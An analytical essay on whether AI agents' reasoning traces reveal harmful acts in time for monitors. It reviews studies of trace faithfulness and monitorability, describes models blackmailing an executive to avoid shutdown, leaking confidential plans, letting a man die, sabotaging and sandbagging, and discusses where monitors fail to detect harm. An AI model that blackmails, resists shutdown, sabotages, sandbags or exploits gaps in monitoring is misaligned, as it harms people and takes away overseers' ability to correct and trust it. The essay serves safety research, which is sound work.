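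METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 incidents in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. Because the catalogue covers only known incidents, it does not give a rate of misconduct, and a company that switches to a new model may find no entries for it.

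### The charge of anthropomorphism

Some researchers think the whole comparison reads too much into a machine's text. The AISI paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", observers took it as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

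Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the AI research, including a reliance on striking excerpts, a lack of control conditions, and words such as "pretending" that imply a mind. The trace about Hale is the kind of excerpt they mean. A simpler explanation than scheming is that the agent's instructions emphasized a single outcome, the mailbox contained one obvious means of achieving it, and the model continued the story. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't show what he wants or how he will behave offstage.

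In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to treating traces as thoughts. They report experiments in which small models learned to solve mazes from examples that included the steps of a search algorithm. The researchers gave some models examples with steps from a different maze, and these models still solved mazes accurately. A trace can therefore help a model without meaning what a human reader takes it to mean. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages will make sense to people, but say that this may be accidental and that the passages may imitate routines in human writing. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) concludes that it is unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring without better evidence that they correspond to internal computation.

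The maze experiments are strong evidence against reading a trace as a transcript of thought, but much weaker evidence against using it as a warning, because they measured whether models found the right path. Anyone with enough runs can count whether threats to Hale are more common after traces that mention the receipt, without knowing what the model thinks, if it thinks at all. The comparison with an actor is also weaker for agents, because a model that plays a blackmailer and has a working email account sends a real threat. Kambhampati and colleagues exempt tool calls from their criticism, since these necessarily have a meaning outside the model.

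The demand for control conditions is harder to answer. An alarming excerpt from a run that ended in blackmail proves little until someone checks how often similar text appears in runs that ended harmlessly. Traces can also give false reassurance. Kambhampati and colleagues report a study in which traces made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

### How far the insider comparison goes

Martin and Mercer anticipate some of this criticism. They note that biologists learned long ago to be wary of attributing human traits to animals, but they think the right kind of anthropomorphism can help form hypotheses. They suggest describing human and AI insiders by the same characteristics, including how deliberate the harmful acts are, who influences them and when the tendency to commit them arises. For example, an AI system could become harmful after deployment because well-meaning developers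 keep modifying its instructions, which Martin and Mercer liken to an employee becoming disaffected.

They are more cautious about traces. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (2025), a later version of their paper, describes chain of thought as a technique for guiding what a model generates and says it does not equate to the human concept of reasoning. The same passage of the original paper notes that people's explanations of themselves are unreliable too.

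That reminder is a fair reply to anyone who demands more of machines than of people, but it gives little support to the first premise. The human explanations it refers to come after the decision, whereas the trace about Hale comes before the email. More importantly, the critical-path model relies mainly on what other people saw an employee do, so it doesn't depend on the employee's explanations being accurate. If a trace is only as reliable as a person's account of their own motives, it is closer to an answer in a security interview than to a concerning behaviour.

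*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy between AI agents and human insiders "precise", on the grounds that the most dangerous insiders sincerely hold a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. That description does not fit most offenders in the studies of sabotage and bank fraud, who wanted revenge or money. The survey also claims that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true only because the survey defines the agent as one that behaves correctly whenever someone tests it.

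Pistillo and colleagues make the boldest claim in a memorandum for Apollo Research, which describes the insider risk from AI models as "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders. They base this on the models' access and their behavior in tests. The US military has put AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In research settings, models have leaked information, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, which might count as theft in a government system. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about damage, since a leaked cable can do the same harm whether a person or a program leaked it.

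By the end, however, the memorandum claims that the models themselves "have become functionally indistinguishable from human personnel". The evidence about access and capability doesn't support that. Models differ from people in speed, number and repeatability, and those differences matter a great deal when detecting an insider or responding to one. Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt its measures for people, including engaging those who seem to be on the path to a damaging act. Security staff may have time to talk to a troubled analyst, but not to an agent that is seconds away from sending an email.

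Pistillo and colleagues' specific recommendations for AI fit agents better. They recommend tests designed to provoke misbehaviour in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that promptly reports and blocks harmful actions, and further controls in case both fail. Agents need automatic monitoring more than employees do, because agents act within seconds and in many copies. Pistillo and colleagues don't specify whether the monitors should read reasoning traces as well as actions, and the comparison with human insiders cannot show whether they should.

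## What a trace reveals: faithfulness and monitorability

A monitor can use only what a model writes down. If the printer agent had leaked the confidential bid after a trace only about prices, the email would have been a monitor's only evidence of the leak. The argument's second premise is that traces carry information about harmful acts. Researchers first tested this premise by checking whether traces are faithful, and the results were poor. Later they checked whether a monitor could infer from a trace what the model had done, and those results were much better.

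### Planting a hint

Researchers cannot yet read a model's computation well enough to compare it with the trace, so they plant a cause and look for its effect. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer. Then they ask again and add a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours D. If the model switches to D, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. The result is a simple share:

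faithfulness rate = switches to the hinted option where the trace mentions the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

The method predates reasoning models. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the written reasoning did not always determine it.

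The best-known figures for reasoning models come from an Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). According to Young, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to questions from MMLU (academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

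Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The written hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate varied a good deal with the type of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced runs in which the trace mentioned it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
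| A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The rates are lowest for hints that work by social pressure and highest for hints that invite cheating, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for misconduct. However, Young worded the hint about unauthorised access as an explicit instruction to use the information, which may have made the model more likely to mention it.

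A model's measured faithfulness rate depends on the test and on the classifier used to score its traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of what counts as a mention. A second classifier, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three language models, raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6% and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

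Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option. A model may leave its reasons out of a short answer because the prompt didn't ask for them. Either way, a monitor that read only the final answers would have missed most of the hints that the traces mention.

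### What a missing hint proves

A model that doesn't mention a hint may not have used it. In Anthropic's original version of the test, the hint gave the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes a simple check in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 198 GPQA questions twice, with no hint either time. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. In a hint test, researchers could have mistaken those 16 for secret use of the hint. Anthropic later corrected for random guesses among all the options, but a model that has already ruled out two of the four will guess correctly more often than the correction allows for.

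*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more broadly that researchers who treat every unmentioned hint as a sign of unfaithfulness assume a model's computation can be cleanly written out as a series of steps. A trace may leave out a real influence because it compresses the computation, much as a person's account of a decision leaves out most of what went into it.

Tests can also overstate faithfulness. Most hints don't change the answer, and earlier researchers counted those runs as faithful by default. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that such runs made up 67–76% of its cases, and that many models failed to mention the hint in them too. The paper also supports the distinction between trained traces and prompted scratchpads. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, scored 43.8 percentage points higher than its predecessor,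 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a hint about unethically obtained information.

Even if these objections are right, a monitor that finds no mention of the rival bid in a trace can't conclude that the bid didn't influence what the agent did. In Young's more favourable results, DeepSeek-R1 still failed to mention the hint in roughly one in four of the answers that the hint had changed.

### Unfaithful but informative

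In an August 2025 reply to this research, METR accepted that traces leave things out but argued that developers can still use them to detect what a model is doing, especially when the model needs written reasoning to do it. To test this, METR built a set of 199 difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers that a model was unlikely to guess. For each model, it kept only the problems the model had failed all ten times, then added a clue that gave away the answer. A model that now answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue.

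METR varied how much work the clues required. Some gave the answer directly, while others hid it. For example, one record of a software change gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to solve each one without writing anything first.

Models often didn't admit to using a clue, even a complex one, but they nearly always wrote out the steps. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it had worked out the answer. In one attempt to make the models hide their reasoning, testers told them to talk like a caveman and to "feel" answers from trees and stars. One model then falsely explained its answer by saying it had counted 92 stars, but a reader could still see what it had done, because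 it had just written out the arithmetic that produced 92 from the clue.

METR then gave the traces to a detector, OpenAI's o3 model, which saw the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue. The detector flagged 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and left 96.2% of the other runs unflagged. It caught about 99% of these runs even when the clue was easy enough to use without reasoning, although the traces for those clues were often unfaithful. Professional testers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to produce unfaithful traces or fool the detector. They found none that fooled it, because attempts at disguise made the traces look odd.

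Part of this success probably comes from the subject matter. A correct answer to a very hard problem should follow from a long derivation, so a detector can flag an answer that lacks one. Attaching a file to an email requires no derivation, so a short trace before that action would look normal.

METR also acknowledges that the set-up was artificial. Without special prompting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR forcefully told the models to use them. The comparison runs, in which the models were given no clue, used easier problems and different prompts, and the detector may have picked up on those differences. METR calls using a clue a "rather strained" stand-in for dangerous behaviour. It expects traces to be least reliable for simple acts, such as flattering a user or favouring an applicant because of a protected characteristic.

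### Why OpenAI measures monitorability

In a December 2025 study for OpenAI, Guan and colleagues go further than METR and measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. They point out that a trace, like a record of some of a model's actions, gives only a partial view of the model, and that nobody expects an action log to contain the model's full computation.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of long multiplication. A model that can compute 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it out may skip that step in its trace. The trace is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can also compute 2 × 2 can follow it easily. They add that faithfulness is hard or impossible to measure, because nobody has the full computation to compare the trace with.

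When a monitor can't use a trace, the remedy depends on the reason. A stronger monitor might decode a garbled plan, but it won't help if the model never wrote the plan down.

Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness but less general. A monitorability score applies to one model, one monitor and one property. A firm that knows its monitor can spot cheating on software tests still knows little about whether the same monitor would spot blackmail.

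### Three kinds of test

Researchers can score a monitor's predictions only if they know the right answers. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations, using three methods to obtain those answers.

*Intervention* tests extend the method of planted hints. In one, the model has to suggest a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and case data. Half the runs also include the patient's own opinion about what is wrong. If the model reaches the patient's diagnosis more often when it has seen the opinion, the opinion must have influenced some of the runs. The monitor has to judge from each trace whether the opinion influenced that run. For every run, the researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the opinion, even when it didn't, so that the monitor can't score well just by working out which prompt the model received.

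A *process* test uses problems that experts know only a few ways to solve. One physics question gives the average lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the distance it travels before it decays, and asks for its speed. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives a speed faster than light, so the solver has to use relativity. The experts listed three valid routes. If a model gives the correct speed, it almost certainly took one of them, and the monitor has to find that route in the trace. But the experts may have missed a route, and a future model could invent a new one.

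An *outcome-property* test is based on a property that researchers can establish from the model's behaviour alone. In one such test, a model receives a copy of OpenAI's code, a realistic programming task and an instruction to carry out some sabotage while doing the task. A second model, which is told about the sabotage, judges whether the first seriously attempted it. The monitor doesn't see the instruction and has to look for credible signs of sabotage. Of the three kinds of test, this one most resembles the work of a security officer, who also has to find the harmful act without being told what it is.

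### Scoring a monitor

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying its true positive rate by its true negative rate. They call the result g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The freight company's 1,000 invented cases can serve as an example. Suppose a monitor flags every trace that mentions damaging information about the customer. It flags 45 of the 50 runs that end in blackmail and leaves 855 of the 950 harmless runs unflagged. The calculation is:

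true positive rate = 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90

true negative rate = 855 ÷ 950 = 0.90

g-mean² = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. A monitor that flags runs at random with probability *p* has a true positive rate of *p* and a true negative rate of 1 − *p*. Its score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.25, when *p* = 0.5, and falls to zero if the monitor flags every run.

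The advantage of g-mean² is that it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves. With a more familiar measure such as accuracy, a model could seem easier to monitor just because it had started cheating less often. The drawback is that very different monitors can get the same score. A monitor that catches 81% of the blackmail and never raises a false alarm also scores 0.81, and many firms would prefer it to the one above. The score also doesn't show what share of the flags are correct, which depends heavily on how rare the harm is.

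Intervention tests need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual runs the hint influenced. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options. Without a hint, the model guesses and picks the hinted option 25% of the time. With the hint, it follows the hint in 80% of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The smallest share of those answers that must be due to the hint is:

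(0.85 − 0.25) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.71

A monitor that flags at least 71% of the hinted answers therefore gets the maximum score for catching them. But the model had followed the hint in 94% of these cases (0.80 ÷ 0.85). A monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the maximum score, and some of the runs it flags could be ones where the model hadn't followed the hint. The underlying difficulty, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), is that researchers compute the score from what happened, but whether the hint caused an answer depends on what the same model would have done without it.

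The adjusted score can also mislead when a hint has almost no effect. One OpenAI test gives the model a reason to get questions about dangerous weapons wrong on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The score on that test fell during one training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the score was mostly measuring noise, but the drop could have been mistaken for a sign that the model had begun to hide what it was doing. They now use one part of the runs to check that the hint has a real effect and another part to score the monitor.

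### What the monitors caught

Guan and colleagues tested OpenAI's reasoning models and, on tasks that needed no tools, three models from other developers. Most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and monitors did much better with the traces than with the actions alone.

The tests favour the trace to some extent. Eight of the 13 evaluations are intervention or process tests, which concern how a model arrived at its answer. A final answer alone can hardly show whether a patient's opinion or a particular theorem influenced it, but an email that leaks a bid is itself evidence of the leak. The average advantage of reading traces is therefore probably larger than the advantage of reading them to catch harmful acts.

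On the outcome-property tests, monitors with access to the trace caught a high share of the misbehaviour. The researchers reviewed the cases the monitors missed and found that, outside one group of tests, the original label seemed to be wrong in every case. That group consisted of impossible tasks, such as answering questions about an image the researchers had removed. Some models lied about having completed the task, and their traces contained no sign of the lie. This fits METR's view, because a lie of this kind requires no planning.

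False alarms were more common on these tests. In the sabotage tests, the monitors often flagged models that had tried to do harm and failed. The scoring counted those flags as mistakes, although most security officers would want to know about such attempts. Guan and colleagues removed some of these runs as a temporary fix.

The results have two further weak points:

- All the monitors were OpenAI models. They may have understood the traces of other OpenAI models better than those of outside models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the lowest trace-only score of the models compared. That model did relatively well when the monitor saw only its actions.
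- In a small number of cases during OpenAI's own training runs, text in a model's final response fooled the monitor. The text seemed designed to fool the program that was grading the model.

The length of the trace clearly affected monitorability. Many reasoning models have a setting for how much they write before they act, and monitors usually did better when Guan and colleagues turned it up. With short traces, monitorability was generally quite low. An employer that saves money by having its agents think briefly may therefore be giving its monitor much less information.

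OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the study, describes a way to recover some monitorability. A developer can use a smaller model that writes more reasoning instead of a large model that writes little. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and easier to monitor, but it costs more to run. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". The estimate is rough because the researchers trained each model only once and measured ability only in mathematics, science and coding.

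A trace's length alone doesn't show whether it is faithful. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, and Young found no consistent relationship between length and faithfulness across models. GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest traces and had the second-highest faithfulness rate, while OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest and ranked tenth out of 12. These findings don't contradict the OpenAI result, which mostly concerns what happens when the same model writes more.

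A monitor can also obtain more text after the event. In a preliminary experiment, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the new trace that the model wrote before replying. This helped the monitors, especially when the original trace was short. The replies alone helped less, much as the models in Young's study mentioned hints in their traces but not in their answers. Follow-up questions could help an investigator, but they come too late to prevent a leak that has already happened.

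### Whether the tests bear on harm

Some researchers who have worked with OpenAI's tests argue that only the outcome-property tests are relevant to catching misbehaviour. They say that intervention tests measure how well a model reports what influenced it, and process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps, but neither measures whether a monitor would notice an agent about to do harm.

The objection is largely right. A model may name every theorem it uses in a physics problem and still attach a confidential bid without comment, because solving the problem requires written work and attaching a file does not. Guan and colleagues' own results provide some evidence for the objection. When they trained a model to avoid three topics in its traces, including cheating on tests, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, an outcome-property test on impossible coding tasks.

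It goes too far in one respect, since the sandbagging test is an intervention test and giving wrong answers on purpose is misbehaviour. OpenAI also has a practical reason for keeping tests in which nothing goes wrong. As models misbehave less often, outcome-property tests produce fewer cases to score, but evaluators can always score a physics problem. Guan and colleagues report that, in current models, results on harmless tasks correlate somewhat with results on misbehaviour, but OpenAI concedes that nobody knows how well the harmless-task results predict failures in real use. Tests on harmless tasks may help evaluators notice that a new model writes less than the last one, but they can't guarantee that a monitor will catch a leak.

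Outcome-property tests depend on correct labels, and a coding task that the researchers believe to be impossible may have an honest solution they overlooked. The sabotage tests also tell the model to do harm. METR observed that the more forcefully it told a model to behave in a certain way, the more often both the instruction and the behaviour appeared in the trace. A model that sabotages code when told to may therefore leave clearer evidence than one that decides on sabotage by itself, as an insider would.

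The evidence most relevant to the second premise is that monitors caught a high share of misbehaviour on the outcome-property tests, while some lies left no sign in the trace. These findings support the premise for harm that requires some reasoning, but much less for harm that an agent can do in one easy step.

These results also describe models from 2025. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 was mostly similar to earlier models in monitorability. However, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

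## Whether harmful acts follow readable deliberation

An agent that writes a trace before every tool call will have written something before it does any harm. The argument's third premise also requires that this text contain the plan, or enough of it for a reader to foresee the act. The printer agent wrote that it would attach the rival bid, and then attached it. It could just as easily have written "I'll reply to the supplier now" and attached the same file.

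### The corporate-email experiment

The best-known traces of this kind come from Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes the experiment and quotes several traces. The researchers told each model that a company had bought it to work as an email agent. They gave it the company's email archive, tools for sending messages and, in some versions, a goal such as promoting American industry. One email revealed that an executive named Kyle meant to replace the model, and another contained evidence of his affair. In some versions, other emails made persuasion look hopeless by showing that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. Five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed him at rates from 79% to 96%.

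GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, began one trace with the threat to its existence and concluded that it should use Kyle's "sensitive personal situation" against him. It then wrote the threatening email. Claude Opus 4 wrote that it could not verify Kyle's claim that its replacement would have the same priorities, and that "self-preservation is critical". In a harsher scenario, Kyle was running out of oxygen in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94% of runs. In one trace it called this "severe" but wrote that it would guarantee Kyle could not carry out the shutdown.

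Anyone who read these texts in time would have known whom the agent was about to harm and how. But Salib quotes them as illustrations and doesn't say how many of the harmful runs had such a trace.

In the leaking version of the experiment, the model faced no threat, but its company had changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. An apparent competitor then wrote to ask for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not suffer for refusing and would gain nothing for itself by leaking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models leaked in 99% or 100%. Salib quotes no trace from these runs, although the reasoning before a leak is what one would most like to see.

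The researchers prompted many of the models to reason and told them that the text was private. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so its trace is a scratchpad that it wrote on request. A model that deliberates because its instructions ask it to may not do so when a business deploys it without that request, and it might then send the threat with no readable reasoning beforehand. The request could also have changed what the models did. A model that has just written about its own survival and its possible sources of leverage may be more likely to use them than one that simply answers its mail.

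Models are under the same pressure to look harmless in a prompted scratchpad as in any other output, so it is more striking that these models wrote out plans for extortion. The pressure may still have kept models from writing out their plans in other runs, and only a count of the runs without written plans would show whether it did.

When the researchers asked the models to first consider whether they were being tested, the models blackmailed and leaked less in the runs where they suspected a test. What a model wrote beforehand therefore helped to predict what it did, though Salib gives no figures for the difference. He acknowledges that traces may not accurately reflect the logic behind an act, and he bases his claim that the harm was purposeful partly on control runs. In those runs, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick in a hundred samples.

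### Needing to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a plan might appear in a trace. The first, necessity, is that a model needs the trace as working memory on hard tasks. People can usually follow what it writes there because models learned to write from human language. The second, propensity, is that a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to.

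Whether a model needs to write out its reasoning or does so only from habit matters most when it has an incentive to hide that reasoning. If a harmful task requires written reasoning, a model that leaves it out will probably fail. A model that writes its reasoning only from habit could leave it out and still succeed. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a model might drop the habit if it learned that a monitor was reading, or if its training penalised long traces. They say that a monitor relying on this habit can detect some misbehaviour, but that a clean trace is then not strong evidence of safety.

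They also admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so. The phrases they cite from misbehaving models include "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". These look more like habit, since a model hardly needs to write such phrases to carry out the act.

Necessity is also limited because the harmful part of a hard task may be easy. Some of the reasoning for the task has to appear in the trace, but the reasoning about the harm may not. Suppose the freight company's agent has to plan deliveries to 60 shops and also decides to leak the furniture chain's prices to a competitor. It might need to write several pages to plan the routes but nothing to plan the leak. Korbak and colleagues accept that even on hard tasks, the visible reasoning could look benign while the incriminating part stays hidden.

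Blackmail in the corporate-email scenario probably doesn't meet the test of necessity. The model has to notice that the man who plans the shutdown is the man having the affair, see that he would give in to keep the affair secret, and write to him. All the facts are in the emails it has just read, and a capable model can connect two of them without writing out its reasoning. A blackmailer who had to find the secret over several weeks, keep up a false identity and plan for the victim's possible replies would need much more written reasoning.

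Leaking a file to a competitor who asks for it is even easier, since the agent only has to attach it. Any warning in the trace would be there because the model tends to write down its reasons or because someone told it to.

When an agent attempts blackmail, its tool calls partly make up for an empty reasoning trace. A threat has to name the secret and the demand, so the draft email reveals the blackmail, and software that holds outgoing mail could catch it before it is sent. An email that leaks a file can look like any other email with an attachment. A trace would therefore add most for leaks, but that is also where the model has the least need to write one.

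Acts of sabotage vary more in how much planning they require. An agent can shut down someone else's computing job with one command, but hiding a flaw in a program so that it survives review and testing takes planning. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require such planning, including an AI system secretly copying itself to outside computers.

### A choice made before any reasoning

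In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba that is not a reasoning model and had no chance to deliberate in writing. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to build 252 dilemmas in which the model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to saving a hundred lives. The harms included threatening to reveal an affair, sending confidential documents to outsiders and halting a software release without permission.

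The main experiment has two stages:

1. The model reads a dilemma and answers with a single letter, one for the harm and one for refusal. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every possible next piece of text. Jaipersaud and Creager convert the scores of the two letters into *w*, the probability that the model picks the harmful one.
2. The letter stays in the transcript, and a new instruction asks the model to act. It has to make one of two tool calls, one of which does the harm. The instruction allows the model to reconsider its answer but forbids any explanation.

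In some runs the model picked its own letter. In others the researchers inserted one, so that they could see what followed even an answer the model would rarely have given. After an inserted harmful letter, the model made the harmful call in 2,483 of 2,520 runs, or 98.5%. After an inserted refusal, it did so in 71 of 2,520, or 2.8%. With a small adjustment for the wording and order of the prompts, the results fit a simple formula:

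share of harmful calls ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × *w*

In one dilemma, the model had to choose between going offline for ten minutes and sending a company's confidential AI model to an outsider. The letter for the harmful option had an average probability of 84%. In 30 runs where the model chose for itself, it picked that letter 24 times, and the tool call matched the letter every time.

The first stage raises a problem for the third premise. The scores exist before the model writes anything about the dilemma, and most are lopsided. In 135 of the 252 dilemmas the model chose the harm almost always, and in 62 almost never. If a reasoning model also begins with a settled preference, its trace may only justify a decision it has already made. Such a model could also act without writing any arguments, since it doesn't need them to decide.

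But the model usually followed a single inserted letter even when it would almost never have chosen that letter itself. The 62 dilemmas in which it almost never chose the harm account for 620 of the 2,520 runs with an inserted harmful letter. Only 37 of the 2,520 runs ended without the harmful call, so the model must have followed the letter in at least 583 of the 620, or 94%. In this set-up, the act depended much more on the text in the transcript than on the earlier preference, and a monitor that read the letter would have had an almost perfect warning.

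The single-letter preference also became a much worse guide once the researchers added a story. They rewrote 94 of the dilemmas as workplace scenarios and asked for a letter, a sentence describing the next step, or a tool call. In the story about the confidential AI model, the probability of the harmful letter fell below one in a thousand, yet the tested model chose to send the confidential model in all ten sentences and all ten tool calls. The question with two letters described the act as a transfer to an unauthorised party, while the chosen sentence mentioned only sending a "checkpoint bundle" to a panel's mailbox. The plainer label may explain why the tested model rejected the harmful act in the letter format but chose it in the sentence format.

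Across the 94 stories, the harmful share was 37.5% for letters, 47.8% for sentences and 73.8% for tool calls. The model described harmful conduct less often than it carried it out. This gap is a reason to be careful with a mild-sounding trace, but it doesn't show that a model would describe one act and then commit another, because the sentences and the tool calls come from separate runs.

Jaipersaud and Creager then put the same 94 dilemmas into a simulated mailbox, their closest equivalent of the corporate-email experiment. The model could read messages and act through tools, again without writing any prose. They varied how much the model had to find out for itself, with 1,880 runs in each version.

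| What the model had at the start | Runs that ended in harm or refusal | Harmful share of those runs | Harmful share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The messages, and a note naming the harmful act as the only way to keep the goal | 76.8% | 59.0% | 45.3% |
| The messages only | 58.5% | 43.4% | 25.4% |
| An unopened mailbox | 15.8% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

These runs show that, for this model, at least some leaks, threats and acts of sabotage need no written deliberation. The model acted harmfully without writing any reasoning about 50 times when the mailbox was unopened, and hundreds of times when the messages were in front of it. The prompt allowed no reasoning trace, so the share of harmful acts with an incriminating trace is necessarily zero.

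The falling rate, on the other hand, would be expected if written reasoning helps a model arrive at the harmful act when it has to put the facts together itself. Most runs with an unopened mailbox ended in neither harm nor refusal. The researchers did not run a version in which the model could write first, so the drop may have other causes, such as the model stopping before it reads the important messages. The labels are also uncertain. One author checked 30 runs and agreed with the automatic judge on 25. In three of the other five, the judge had counted a polite request as a threat.

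Jaipersaud and Creager limit their claim about the letter to the two-stage test and say that it need not hold for agents with more freedom. The claim also rests on one model that was not trained to reason at length before acting. A reasoning model's initial preference may change during its reasoning. The influence of plan-forming sentences in Macar and colleagues' blackmail traces suggests that part of the decision is made in the text. A direct test would measure the model's preference before and after the trace and count how often it changes.

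### What recent models wrote before sabotage

Reasoning models write long traces before they misbehave in tests, though the traces can be hard to interpret. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training against scheming (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend). *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* discusses some of the transcripts. In one, a model takes a misaligned action in a test called "Powerseeking Survey Falsification", and in another, it deliberately underperforms on a set of questions. According to the discussion, the reason for the misaligned action is "not directly interpretable" from the trace, which is long and rambling and uses the model's own vocabulary, so it fits several incompatible explanations.

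An unclear motive matters less for a warning than an unclear plan. Security staff who read that a technician is about to delete the billing system can lock his account without knowing why he wants to do it. Similarly, a monitor can act on a trace that contains a decision to answer wrongly, but if the decision is as unclear as the motive, it may have to wait for the model's answers. Individual transcripts can't show how often each case occurs, because the researchers chose them as examples.

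Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on testing the 2026 model, describes a test in which the model took over a run that already contained small acts of sabotage against a research project. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test measures whether a model continues sabotage that it did not start, not whether it would start sabotage itself.

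When Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning often failed to match what it did. monkfrom.earth, a personal blog, gives the mismatch as 65% of these cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The figure could easily pass for the share of sabotage without an incriminating trace, but the direction of the mismatch makes all the difference:

- If the reasoning describes the sabotage and the visible output disguises it, the trace is the best warning available, and a monitor that reads only the output will miss the harm.
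- If the reasoning looks innocent and the actions continue the sabotage, the trace is misleading, and a monitor would do better to read only the actions.

According to the blog, the figure means that traces can't be trusted for monitoring. According to the notes on the card, the outputs were unfaithful to the reasoning, which implies covert behaviour. That sounds more like the first case. Neither account separates the two cases, so the 65% can't be used to work out how many harmful acts had an incriminating trace. Even the low figures for the older models wouldn't show this, because a trace can match an act without making clear that the act is harmful.

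Episodes from the same model differ in whether readable deliberation comes before the harmful act. In one, an early version of Mythos Preview accidentally obtained the exact answer to a test question by a prohibited method. Claw Times, citing the system card, reports that the model's reasoning then included the line "Need to make sure the final answer doesn't look too accurate." The line appeared after the model had the answer but before it submitted a disguised one, so a monitor could have stopped the deception but not the breach that led to it.

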